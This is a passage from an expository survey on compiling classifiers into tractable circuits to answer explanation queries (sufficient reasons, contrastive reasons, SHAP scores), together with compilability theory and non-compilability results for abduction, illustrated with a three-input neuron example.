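# Compiling a classifier once to answer many explanation queries: what is fixed, what varies, and what compilation costs

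## What is compiled, and what is an explanation query?

Knowledge compilation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to do hard logical work in advance. It is useful when a piece of information stays the same for a long time, questions about it keep arriving, and answering each one from scratch would take too long. In the off-line phase, a program translates the information once into a form that allows fast answers. It then uses that form to answer queries in the on-line phase. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), which shaped much of the field, describes the motive as moving as much of the computation as possible into the off-line phase, so that this work is spread over all the later queries.

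A trained classifier suits this arrangement because it stays the same while the applicants change. A bank may use the same credit classifier for a year, during which thousands of applicants may want to know why their application failed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proposed translating a classifier once and then computing each explanation from the translation.

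### A classifier as a Boolean function

Most of the exact results concern classifiers with Boolean or discrete features. A Boolean classifier has n features, each with the value 0 or 1, and its output is also 0 or 1. An instance is one complete assignment of values to the features, so there are 2ⁿ instances. How the classifier computes its output does not matter for this purpose. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a medical classifier that uses probability theory to combine three yes/no test results and outputs "pregnant" when the probability reaches 0.90. There are only eight possible inputs, so this classifier is equivalent to a table with eight rows.

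From here on, we use an even smaller example from *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020). It is a single artificial neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | C | A + B − C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
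| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four instances get the output 1. Writing the values in the order A, B, C, they are 010, 100, 110 and 111, and in the language of logic they are the function's satisfying assignments. If C is 0, one of A and B is enough; if C is 1, both must be 1. As a formula:

[¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B]

Shi and colleagues get this same function from a neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52. So two neurons with different weights can have the same table, and every explanation discussed below depends only on the table.

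A table is no use for large n. An image of 256 black or white pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. One compact alternative is the ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, a graph that tests the variables one after another in a fixed order. In the order A, B, C the neuron's OBDD has four decision nodes:

- The root tests A. The value 0 leads to a first B node and the value 1 to a second B node.
- At the first B node (reached with A = 0), B = 0 ends in output 0 and B = 1 leads to the C node.
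- At the second B node (reached with A = 1), B = 1 ends in output 1 and B = 0 leads to the C node.
- At the C node, C = 0 ends in output 1 and C = 1 ends in output 0.

For the instance 100, the path runs from the root to the second B node, then to the C node, then to output 1. A full decision tree over three variables would have seven decision nodes. The diagram has fewer because some paths stop early and both B nodes lead to the same C node. On larger functions, this sharing can save many nodes or almost none.

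### Questions about one decision

An explanation query is a question about why the classifier gave a particular instance its output. For example, a user might want to know why the instance A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 has output 1. "Why" can mean several things, and each has its own definition in the literature.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision, but no longer does if any value is dropped. The instance 100 has exactly one, A = 1 together with C = 0. With those two values the sum is 1 + B, which is at least 1 whatever B is. Dropping A = 1 would allow 000, and dropping C = 0 would allow 101, both of which get output 0. An instance can have more than one sufficient reason. The instance 110 has three, since any two of its three values are enough. Shih and colleagues introduced sufficient reasons as "PI-explanations", where PI stands for prime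 implicant, the term in logic for a minimal guarantee of this kind. Other authors prefer "abductive explanation".

A *contrastive reason* is a smallest set of features whose values could change so that the decision changes, where "smallest" again means that no feature can be dropped from the set. The instance 100 has two contrastive reasons, {A} and {C}, because flipping either feature alone changes the output to 0. Flipping B alone leaves the output at 1. Darwiche calls contrastive reasons necessary reasons.

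Some authors use *counterfactual* for contrastive reasons themselves. Here it means a complete instance that gets the other output, normally one that differs from the original in as few features as possible. The nearest counterfactuals to 100 are 000 and 101, each one flip away, while the nearest to 110 are two flips away. Shi and colleagues call this distance the robustness of the instance. With Boolean features, flipping every feature in a contrastive reason gives a counterfactual. When features have more than two values, some ways of changing them may not work. Darwiche describes a patient whose diagnosis depends on diabetes, weight and blood type, and for whom weight and blood type together form a contrastive reason. There are six ways to change both. Changing them to underweight and type O reverses the diagnosis, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not.

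Shih and colleagues also defined the *minimum-cardinality explanation*, which identifies the "on" features responsible for a positive decision. It is meant for features that are on or off, such as positive and negative test results. The procedure leaves every 0 as it is and switches off as many 1s as possible while the output stays at 1. (For a negative decision, the roles of 0 and 1 are exchanged.) Despite its name, the result can differ from the shortest sufficient reason. The instance 100 is its own explanation, because only A is on and switching it off loses the positive decision. The instance 111 has two minimum-cardinality explanations, 100 and 010, each with a single feature on, but its only sufficient reason is A = 1 with B = 1. A alone is enough for a positive decision in 100 only because the procedure has also switched off C. Shih and colleagues prove that minimum-cardinality explanations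 match the shortest sufficient reasons when the classifier is monotone, meaning that turning a feature on never turns a positive decision negative. The neuron is not monotone, since C counts against a positive decision.

A feature's *SHAP score* is the average change in the classifier's expected output when that feature's value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. For the instance 100, if all eight instances are equally likely at the start, the expected output is 1/2. Learning A = 1 first raises it to 3/4, learning C = 0 next raises it to 1, and learning B = 0 last changes nothing. In a different order, the changes have different sizes. Over the six orders, A = 1 adds 1/4 four times and 1/2 twice, so its score is 1/3. C = 0 also scores 1/3. B = 0 subtracts 1/4 in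 four orders and changes nothing in two, so its score is −1/6. The three scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the actual output and the initial expected output.

So B gets a score half the size of the others, though it appears in neither the sufficient reason nor any contrastive reason. Both calculations are correct. The SHAP score averages over situations in which A or C is still unknown, and in those situations B = 0 makes a favourable decision less likely. Researchers disagree about whether such an average should count as an explanation. Marques-Silva, one of the main advocates of logical definitions, argues in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that explanations based on such scores can mislead people who rely on them.

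### Questions about the whole classifier

*On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) separates explanation queries, which concern one input, from *verification queries*, which concern the classifier as a whole. Verification queries include how many instances fall in a class and whether a feature is irrelevant to it. For example, someone inspecting a fruit classifier may expect greenness to have no bearing on whether a fruit is classified as a banana, and may want to check. For the neuron, four of the eight instances are positive and no feature is irrelevant. Raising A or B never turns a positive instance negative, and raising C never turns a negative instance positive.

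This difference matters for compilation because it affects how much work remains on-line. A verification query about an unchanging classifier has one answer, which a program can compute once and store, whereas each new instance brings its own explanation queries. The two kinds of query still share many techniques. For example, counting instances looks like a verification task, but it is also needed to compute a SHAP score.

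### Why the questions are hard

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input, and a few of these classes recur throughout this subject.

- P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard case is whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment itself is the proof.
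- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof, for instance whether a formula is true under all assignments.
- #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting such proofs, for instance how many satisfying assignments a formula has.
- The polynomial hierarchy is a tower of classes that starts with P, NP and coNP, in which each higher level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all".

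Hardness results in this area usually assume that P and NP differ, and the stronger results usually assume that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The hierarchy collapses if all its levels are equal from some point on.

Explanation queries fall into these classes. Checking whether A = 1 and C = 0 guarantee the decision is in coNP, because a single instance with those values and the other output refutes the guarantee. Checking whether changing a given set of features can reverse a decision is in NP, because a single successful change proves that it can. SHAP scores depend on expected outputs, and therefore on counting. Shi and colleagues prove that, for general formulas, deciding whether the nearest counterfactual lies beyond a given distance is coNP-complete, which means as hard as anything in coNP. Finding the average distance over all positive instances is at least as hard as deciding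 whether a formula has at least k satisfying assignments.

These worst cases affect classifiers in common use. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine explanation and verification queries for each of seven families of classifier. Decision trees have a polynomial-time algorithm for all nine. Unless P = NP, random forests, boosted trees, two kinds of neural network, decision lists and formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "ands") have none for any of them. Compilation is therefore hardly necessary for a single decision tree, but it is needed for forests and networks, which people often choose for their accuracy.

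### Gates that make the answers cheap

The translation usually produces a circuit in negation normal form (an NNF circuit), which consists of and-gates and or-gates, with negation applied only to variables. The neuron's formula is already an NNF circuit. Its top gate is an or-gate with two and-gates below it. The left and-gate takes ¬C and the output of another or-gate, A ∨ B. The right and-gate takes C, A and B.

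Any Boolean function has an NNF circuit, so the form alone does not make queries easier, but restricting the gates can. A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of each and-gate share no variables. Both and-gates in the example meet this condition. On the left, one input mentions only C and the other only A and B, and on the right, each input is a different variable. Decomposability makes it easy to check whether a circuit has a satisfying assignment. Because the inputs of an and-gate share no variables, assignments that satisfy each input can be combined, so the gate is satisfiable exactly when every input is. This fails for A ∧ ¬A, where each input is satisfiable but the gate is not. In a decomposable circuit, one sweep from the variables up to the top gate determines whether the circuit is satisfiable.

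A circuit is *deterministic* if at most one input of each or-gate can be true at a time. The top or-gate satisfies this condition because its left input requires C = 0 and its right input requires C = 1. The small gate A ∨ B does not, because A and B can both be 1.

The failure makes counts wrong. Suppose a program computes the share of assignments that make each gate true by multiplying at and-gates and adding at or-gates. At A ∨ B it adds 1/2 and 1/2 and gets 1, but the correct share is 3/4, because the sum counts the case A = B = 1 twice. Replacing the gate with A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) fixes this, since the sum becomes 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The left and-gate then has the share 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, the right one has 1/8, and the top gate has 1/2, which is four assignments out of eight. To find the expected output given A = 1, the program replaces A with "true" throughout, an operation called conditioning,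 and repeats the calculation. The result is 3/4, which was used in the SHAP scores above.

The repaired circuit is both decomposable and deterministic, and circuits with both properties are called d-DNNF circuits. Every OBDD can be read as one. A node that tests X, with the subdiagram f₁ for X = 1 and f₀ for X = 0, stands for (X ∧ f₁) ∨ (¬X ∧ f₀). This is deterministic because the two halves can never be true together, and decomposable because no path tests a variable twice, so X does not occur again in f₁ or f₀. Darwiche also uses *or-decomposability*, which requires that the inputs of each or-gate share no variables. The gate A ∨ B has this property, but the top gate does not. Which restriction a compiler should aim for depends on the queries the circuit will have to answer.

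### The bargain

All these sweeps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, or nearly so. The hard part is compiling the classifier into the circuit. If a program could always produce a small circuit of this kind quickly, it could also count satisfying assignments quickly, and the complexity classes above would collapse into one another. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest probabilistic classifiers, into an ordered decision diagram is NP-hard.

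One slow translation lets the user answer many queries quickly. *Compile!* (Marquis, 2015) gives the condition for this to save time: for some number of queries, compiling and then answering them all from the compiled form must take less time than answering them all directly. The condition may not hold for a single easy query, and Darwiche and Marquis remark that one consistency test does not justify compiling anything. The answers are fast relative to the size of the circuit, but the circuit may be exponentially larger than the classifier. For that reason, the formal notion of a *compilable* problem requires the compiled form to have polynomial size.

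### From faulty circuits to classifiers

People compiled logical descriptions once to answer many queries long before anyone used the approach to explain classifiers. One early use was diagnosis, where an engineer has a logical description of a misbehaving device and wants to know which components could be broken. The common method in the 1980s and 1990s, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, kept explicit lists of minimal sets of assumptions, and these lists tended to grow exponentially even for simple devices. *Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions* (Darwiche, 1998) replaced the lists with a decomposable NNF circuit that represents all diagnoses at once. The circuit has linear size for devices whose wiring contains no cycles, and in general a program can extract the diagnoses with the fewest faults in time linear in the circuit's size. *A More General Theory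 of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) credits this line of work with leading to the general study of compiled languages that Darwiche and Marquis published in 2002.

Abduction, the inference from effects to causes, also has a fixed part and a varying part. Liberatore and Schaerf, in *Compilability of Abduction*, use the example of a car that will not start. We know in advance that a flat battery stops a car from starting, but we learn that a particular car has not started only when it happens. A program can therefore process the general knowledge before there is anything to explain. The term "abductive explanation" for a sufficient reason comes from this tradition. Marques-Silva notes that researchers came to logical explanations of classifiers both from abduction and from the prime implicants of Boolean functions, and that the two definitions are equivalent.

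By then compiled circuits were used well beyond logic. *Knowledge compilation* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2024) lists probabilistic reasoning as an early application, and database theory and the explanation of classifiers among the others. In 2018, Shih and colleagues combined probabilistic reasoning with the explanation of classifiers. Their classifiers were Bayesian networks, which represent a probability distribution as a graph of dependent variables. A method for compiling the simplest of these networks had existed since 2003. Shih and colleagues added a method for a wider class of networks, the two explanation queries, and algorithms that answer those queries from the compiled diagram.

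One of their test cases was a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 yes/no votes. For one Republican whom it classified correctly, they found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which have nine votes. The same decision has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with three yes-votes. The explanation for why the classifier labeled this member a Republican can therefore be nine votes or three, depending on whether the query is for a shortest sufficient reason or a minimum-cardinality explanation.

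## Which part of the problem is fixed and which part varies?

Compilation can help only if a large part of a problem is known before the queries arrive. *Preprocessing of intractable problems* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2002) introduced the usual formal framework, which defines a yes/no problem as a set S of pairs (x, y). The fixed part x is known early, the varying part y arrives late, and a pair belongs to S when the answer is yes.

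*Parameterized Compilability* (Arteche Echeverría, 2022) gives the example of a city's street map. The map is x, two places on it are y, and the question is whether any route connects them. An off-line program can label every place with its connected region. The labels take little more space than the map, and comparing two of them answers any later question. Searching the map each time would also take only polynomial time, so the saving is modest. The framework is mainly of interest for problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

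A problem S is *compilable* if there are a function f and a set of pairs S′ that meet three conditions:

- (x, y) is in S exactly when (f(x, |y|), y) is in S′, where |y| is the length of y.
- The length of f's output is at most polynomial in the lengths of x and y.
- A program can decide membership in S′ in polynomial time.

The function f is the compiler, and the test for S′ is the on-line algorithm. The full name for this property is "compilable to P". If the test for S′ is in NP instead, the problem is compilable to NP. Arteche Echeverría points out that this can still be useful, because SAT solvers (programs that search for satisfying assignments) are often fast in practice.

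### Unlimited time, limited space

The definition limits the length of f's output but not the time needed to compute it. For example, a program that tries all 2ⁿ instances to see whether a classifier ever outputs 1 may run for exponential time, but its output is a single bit.

Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010), in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, explain why preprocessing time has to be unlimited. If preprocessing had to finish in polynomial time, preprocessing and answering together would be a polynomial-time algorithm, so no NP-hard problem could benefit unless P = NP. A time limit makes more sense for problems that are already easy. For example, *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) studies problems where a program preprocesses the input in linear time and then answers each question in constant time.

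Cadoli and colleagues do not require f to be computable. This makes their impossibility results stronger, because ruling out every function also rules out every program. Chen (2015) requires computability in *Parameter Compilation*, arguing that nobody could use a compiler that no computer can run. But Chen knows of no natural computable problem for which the requirement makes a difference.

Without the limit on length, f could write out the answers for all 2ⁿ instances in a table, and every question about an instance would count as compilable. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, exclude exponentially large lookup tables for the same reason when they compare logical languages. The limit also keeps "polynomial time" meaningful, because polynomial time is defined relative to the length of the input. Otherwise, a compiler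 could append 2ⁿ zeros to the classifier, and trying every instance would take polynomial time in the length of the padded input.

The function f also receives the length of y, so a compiler can prepare for queries of that length without receiving the queries themselves. If it received y, it could simply store the answer. Cadoli and colleagues allow this because some impossibility results cannot be proved otherwise, and because a problem that is not compilable with this help is not compilable without it. They also show that an upper bound on the length works as well as the exact length. For a query that consists of one instance, the length adds no information, because an instance has one value per feature and the compiler can work out its length from the classifier.

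### When a table is enough

The answer to the verification query "Does the decision ever depend on feature i?" is yes if two instances that differ only in feature i get different outputs. Suppose the classifier is ψ ∧ z, where ψ can be any formula that does not mention z. The decision depends on z exactly when ψ is satisfiable, so the query is NP-hard for classifiers given as formulas.

But a classifier with n features allows only n versions of this question. An off-line program can answer each of them, however long that takes, and store the answers as n bits. The on-line program then answers the query about feature i by reading bit i. For the neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, the bits are 1, 1, 1. If the condition were A + B ≥ 1, which doesn't depend on C, the bits would be 1, 1, 0.

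A table for the explanation query "Can changing at most k features reverse the decision for this instance?" needs an entry for every instance, giving the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The neuron's table has eight entries: 2 for the instances 001 and 110, and 1 for the other six. The House of Representatives classifier, with 16 votes, would need 65,536 entries, which a laptop can easily store. A classifier of 256-pixel images would need far too many to store. The definition concerns how the table's size grows with the number of features n, and its 2ⁿ entries eventually exceed every polynomial in n.

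A problem can be compilable even when a table of all its answers is too large. Arteche Echeverría shows this with Term Inference. The fixed part is a formula, and the varying part is a list of variables with a required value for each. The question is whether every satisfying assignment has all those values. For a bank's classifier, it might be whether every approved applicant has a job and no recent default. Each of n variables can be required to be true, required to be false or left off the list, so there are 3ⁿ possible lists. But the answer for a list is yes exactly when the answer for each of its items is yes, so it is enough to check the 2n single items off-line and store 2n bits. Without preprocessing, the problem is coNP-complete.

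This shortcut no longer works for Formula Inference, where the question that arrives after preprocessing can be any formula instead of a list of values. Formula Inference is also coNP-complete without preprocessing, but Cadoli and colleagues proved that it is not compilable unless P = NP. So two coNP-complete problems can differ in whether they are compilable.

### From abduction to classifiers

Researchers applied this framework to abduction, among other problems. Liberatore and Schaerf define an abduction problem by a theory T, a set H of possible causes and a set M of observations. An explanation is a subset of H that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies M.

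In one of Liberatore and Schaerf's examples, someone gets an error message when processing a document in the typesetting system TeX. The set H contains four possible causes: a macro has the wrong arguments, it needs a certain package, it is incompatible with that package, or the version of TeX is wrong. Under the theory T, each cause produces an error, and the macro cannot both need the package and be incompatible with it. Of the 16 subsets of H, 11 are explanations, because the empty set explains nothing and four others contain both contradictory causes. T and H are known before anyone processes the document, so they are the fixed part, and the error message is the varying part. Liberatore and Schaerf prove that preprocessing T and H does not make abduction tractable in general, assuming the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

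For explanation queries, the classifier is fixed and the instance varies. The classifier takes the place of the theory T, but the set H of possible causes is no longer fixed, because a sufficient reason can contain only feature values that the instance has. The decision to be explained also depends on the instance.

The definition covers only yes/no problems, so an explanation query must be a question such as "Does this instance have a sufficient reason with at most k features?" The number k is part of y. In practice, programs return the reasons themselves. For example, *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents an algorithm that compiles a Bayesian network classifier into one circuit per class. Other programs then use these circuits to compute the reasons for individual decisions.

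### Other ways to divide the problem

Sometimes a user already has a candidate reason and wants to check it. Liberatore and Schaerf put the candidate in the varying part along with the observation, and this also works for classifiers. A candidate is a partial instance, which gives values to some features and leaves the others open. There are 3ⁿ candidates, so a table would again be too large, but a d-DNNF circuit can answer the query if the classifier has a small one. The program conditions the circuit on the candidate's values and checks whether the output is the same however the open features are filled in.

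SHAP scores also require a probability distribution over the instances, which can be either fixed or varying. A bank that always compares applicants with last year's applicants can treat the distribution as fixed and compile it together with the classifier. An analyst who wants to compare several populations needs it to vary. If the features are independent, the distribution consists of n probabilities, which the program can insert into the same circuit. With all three probabilities at 1/2, the neuron's expected output is 1/2. If C = 1 has probability 1/4 instead, the expected output rises to 5/8, and nothing has to be recompiled. A distribution with many dependencies may be a large Bayesian network. There is more to gain from compiling such a distribution, but every change to it requires recompiling.

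Background constraints rule out impossible combinations of features, such as a three-year-old applicant with a driving licence. A permanent constraint belongs in the fixed part. A user might also want to impose a temporary one, for instance to see how the classifier treats people without a degree. Conditioning can handle a constraint that only sets some features to given values, but an arbitrary formula is much harder. For a classifier that always outputs 1, asking whether any instance that satisfies the constraint gets a positive decision is the same as asking whether the constraint is satisfiable. Compiling the classifier doesn't make this easier, because all the difficulty is in the constraint, which varies.

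The division between x and y has to follow the order in which the information arrives, because a compiler given unlimited time and the whole problem can solve anything computable. Arteche Echeverría shows why relabeling a difficult item as fixed is not a solution. A standard reduction turns Formula Inference into Term Inference, which is compilable, but it merges the formula that arrives late with the one that arrives early, so the compiler would need the question in advance.

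Sometimes the query is fixed and the classifier varies. A regulator might ask the same question about the classifiers of fifty banks, such as whether an applicant's sex is part of any sufficient reason. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* considers both arrangements for a different problem, checking whether a hardware circuit or communication protocol has a required property. Engineers may check many properties of one system, or write a property before the system exists and later check several designs against it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the problem remains PSPACE-hard in both cases, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

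*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) takes the query as fixed and the classifier and instance as input. It presents a language, ExplAIner, in which a user writes the kind of explanation they want as a logical formula. It then measures how the time to evaluate one formula grows with the size of the classifier and the instance, which database researchers call *data complexity*. "Fixed" has a stronger meaning here than it does for Cadoli and colleagues, whose fixed part can be of any length. In data complexity the formula has a constant length, so its effect on the running time is also treated as a constant, however large.

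A query can be hard to answer even when it is fixed. Arenas and colleagues show that an earlier language, FOIL, has fixed queries that are hard for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, even when the classifier is a decision tree. ExplAIner restricts how formulas can be built, and any fixed query in it needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. This holds for every class of classifiers for which a program can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial instance are positive, or all negative. d-DNNF circuits meet this condition, so a bank could compile its classifier into one and then run ExplAIner queries on it. Some queries would still be slow in the worst case, because ExplAIner contains queries that are NP-complete even for decision trees.

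Chen describes all these divisions more flexibly, using a function that extracts from the input whatever is to be compiled, rather than splitting the input into a pair. The function could extract the classifier, the query or some feature that many inputs share.

### What the definition leaves out

A problem can be compilable even if nobody could ever finish compiling it. One example is computing the n bits that record which of a classifier's n features matter. The simplest way is to compare all pairs of instances that differ in one feature. With 16 features there are 524,288 such pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. With 256 features there are 2²⁵⁵ pairs for each feature, too many to compare. A SAT solver may find the bits much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

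The definition also allows a polynomial of any degree. If users want to check only candidate reasons with at most k features, where k is a constant, the number of candidates is polynomial in n, so a table with one entry per candidate is allowed. For 256 features, the table has 131,073 entries when k = 2 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ when k = 9, the length of the shortest sufficient reasons in the House example. Arteche Echeverría studies a different condition, under which the size of the compiled form can depend on k in any way but can grow only as a fixed power of the size of the rest of the input. These tables would not meet that condition, because the power of n increases with k.

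The definition does not include the number of queries either. A problem has the same status whether one applicant asks for an explanation or a million do, although the amount of computation per applicant is very different.

A problem that is not compilable may still be worth compiling in a particular case. Marquis considers the definition of compilability too coarse for judging applications, because it concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large inputs, while an application involves only one or a few. A bank's single classifier may have a small circuit even if other classifiers of the same type have enormous ones. Similarly, *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* notes that none of the earlier methods for compiling logical formulas could guarantee an improvement in the worst case, but that experiments had shown them to be valuable in many practical situations.

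## When does no preprocessing help?

Describing one working compiler is enough to prove that a problem is compilable, but proving that it isn't requires ruling out every function f with polynomial-size output, including uncomputable ones. For a problem in NP or coNP, nobody knows how to do this without an extra assumption. An unconditional proof would also show that P and NP differ, because any problem in P is compilable with no preprocessing. The known results therefore show only that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if the problem were compilable.

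### Classes for problems with a fixed part

Cadoli and colleagues define a *compilability class* for each ordinary complexity class C, including P, NP, coNP and the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem belongs to the compilability class for C if the question that remains after f has processed the fixed part is in C. The compilable problems are those in the compilability class for P.

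Every problem in C belongs to the compilability class for C, since the preprocessing function f can return the fixed part unchanged. Preprocessing helps when it moves a problem to a lower class. It moves Term Inference from coNP to P, but it does not lower the class of Formula Inference. Cadoli and colleagues prove that Formula Inference is complete for the compilability class for coNP, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

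The link with the polynomial hierarchy is *advice*, an extra string that a machine receives along with its input. The string has polynomial length, is the same for all inputs of the same length, and may be impossible to compute. P/poly is the class of problems that a machine with advice can solve in polynomial time. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if P/poly contains NP, the hierarchy collapses to its second level, and Yap extended the result to higher levels in 1983.

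Advice resembles the output of a compiler that is given only the size of the problem. One can prove non-compilability by finding, for each size, a single fixed part general enough for every hard question of that size. If this fixed part had a small compiled form, that form could serve as advice.

### Reductions that keep the two parts separate

An ordinary reduction may mix the fixed part with the varying part, as the one from Formula Inference to Term Inference does. Cadoli and colleagues use a reduction with three functions instead. To reduce problem A to problem B, f₁ translates the fixed part and g translates the varying part. A third function, f₂, extracts a string from the fixed part for g to use:

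(x, y) is in A exactly when (f₁(x, |y|), g(f₂(x, |y|), y)) is in B.

The outputs of f₁ and f₂ must have polynomial length, and g must run in polynomial time. The new varying part can depend on x through f₂, but the new fixed part can depend on y only through its length. If B is compilable, A is too, because a compiler for A can compile f₁(x, |y|) and store f₂(x, |y|) with the result.

Finding such a reduction from scratch can be laborious. Liberatore (2001), in *Monotonic reductions, representative equivalence, and compilation of intractable problems*, gave conditions for reusing an existing hardness proof. The starting point is an ordinary reduction that turns each input of a hard problem A into a fixed part and a varying part of B. The inputs of A are grouped by size, and each size has one representative input. The main condition, *representative equivalence*, holds if replacing the fixed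 part built from an input with the one built from its representative, while keeping the varying part, never changes the answer. There must also be a way to pad an input to any larger size without changing its answer. If these conditions hold and A is hard for a class C, then B is hard for the compilability class for C.

*On the Complexity of Second-Best Abductive Explanations* (Liberatore and Schaerf, 2018) illustrates the condition with formulas whose clauses have three literals each. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is an "or" of literals. A formula's size is its number of variables, n. The representative is the formula containing every possible three-literal clause over n variables. Padding adds clauses that are always true, such as v ∨ ¬v.

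### Moving the theory into the observation

In *Compilability of Abduction*, Liberatore and Schaerf apply this method to abduction, where the theory T and the possible causes H are fixed and the observations M vary. They reduce an abduction problem to an equivalent one whose theory contains no specific knowledge.

The construction lists every three-literal clause γᵢ over the variables of the problem, whether or not T contains it. For each one it introduces two new variables, cᵢ for "this clause is in T" and dᵢ for "this clause is not in T". The new theory has two rules for every i:

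- cᵢ → γᵢ, so assuming cᵢ switches the clause on.
- ¬cᵢ ∨ ¬dᵢ, so cᵢ and dᵢ cannot both be true.

The set of possible causes now also includes all the new variables. The new observation contains everything in M, plus cᵢ for each clause in T and dᵢ for each clause not in T.

An explanation has to account for all of these observations. No rule in the new theory derives cᵢ or dᵢ, so every explanation has to assume exactly the ones that were observed. This switches on the clauses of T and no others, so the explanations of the new problem are those of the original problem with these assumptions added. Without the dᵢ, an explanation could switch on a clause that T doesn't contain and use it to derive the observation.

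The TeX example from the previous section has five variables, so it has 80 possible three-literal clauses. Its theory has five rules of two literals each, which can be rewritten as ten clauses of three literals. The new observation then has 81 items: the error message, ten cᵢ and 70 dᵢ. The new theory would be the same for any other five-variable problem with the same possible causes. If the problem is also padded so that it has as many causes as other variables, the fixed part depends only on the problem's size and gives a compiler no other information about it.

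So preprocessing leaves each of the main questions about abduction as hard as before:

| Question | Still hard after preprocessing for |
|---|---|
| Existence: is there an explanation? | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Verification: is this set an explanation? | Dᵖ |
| Relevance: does some explanation contain this cause? | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessity: is there an explanation, and do all of them contain this cause? | Π₂ᵖ |

Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether something exists that works in all cases, and Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Dᵖ contains problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. For verification, the NP question is whether the candidate is consistent with the theory, and the coNP question is whether it implies the observation.

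Liberatore and Schaerf get similar results when only the best explanations count, for instance those with the fewest causes. Their theorem covers any ranking in which dropping a cause always improves an explanation and adding the same new cause to two explanations does not change which is better. Because the reduction goes from each problem to itself, a problem that is hard for a class stays hard for that class after preprocessing, even when the problem's exact complexity is unknown.

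### Horn theories

Deciding whether an explanation exists is still NP-complete when the theory is restricted to Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation, so it can express a rule such as "a and b imply c" but not "a implies b or c". A program can decide in polynomial time whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent and what it implies, so verifying an explanation is easy if no ranking is involved.

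Liberatore and Schaerf show that preprocessing does not remove this remaining difficulty. Their construction only needs to list the possible Horn clauses instead of all clauses. If γᵢ is a Horn clause, so are cᵢ → γᵢ and ¬cᵢ ∨ ¬dᵢ, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The proof fails for *definite* Horn clauses, which have exactly one unnegated literal, because it uses the clauses ¬cᵢ ∨ ¬dᵢ, which have none. Most of the questions are easy for definite Horn theories anyway. These theories are consistent with any set of causes, so a program can assume all the causes at once and check whether the observation follows.

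The problem becomes hard again if the user wants an explanation with as few causes as possible. Liberatore and Schaerf replace the dᵢ with n + 1 copies of each cᵢ, where n is the number of possible causes, and a clause is switched on only if all its copies are assumed. Switching on a clause outside T would then require n + 1 extra assumptions, which is more than any explanation of the original problem contains. A smallest explanation never does this, so the dᵢ are unnecessary.

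### A derivation for classifiers

These theorems are about abduction from a theory, but the same idea gives a result about classifiers. For each size, the derivation needs a single classifier general enough to contain every hard question.

Take n ordinary features x₁, …, xₙ and list every term tᵢ that consists of three literals on different features, such as x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ x₇. Give each term its own switch feature cᵢ. The classifier outputs 1 when at least one term is both true and switched on:

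Dₙ = (c₁ ∧ t₁) ∨ (c₂ ∧ t₂) ∨ … ∨ (cₘ ∧ tₘ)

This is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) that depends only on n. It has m = 8 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 terms, so m is 960 for n = 10 and grows roughly as n³.

Fixing the value of every switch selects some of the terms, and Dₙ then behaves like the DNF made of those terms. For n = 3 there are eight terms, one for each assignment to the three features. Switching on the four that match 010, 100, 110 and 111 turns D₃ into the neuron used in the earlier examples. In general, the switches can produce any DNF ψ whose terms have three literals.

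Suppose the switches select ψ and at least one selected term is true, so the output is 1. A user asks whether the switch values alone guarantee this output. They do exactly when ψ is a tautology, meaning it is true for every assignment to x₁, …, xₙ. The switch values for the neuron don't guarantee it, since 000 gets output 0. Deciding whether such a DNF is a tautology is coNP-complete.

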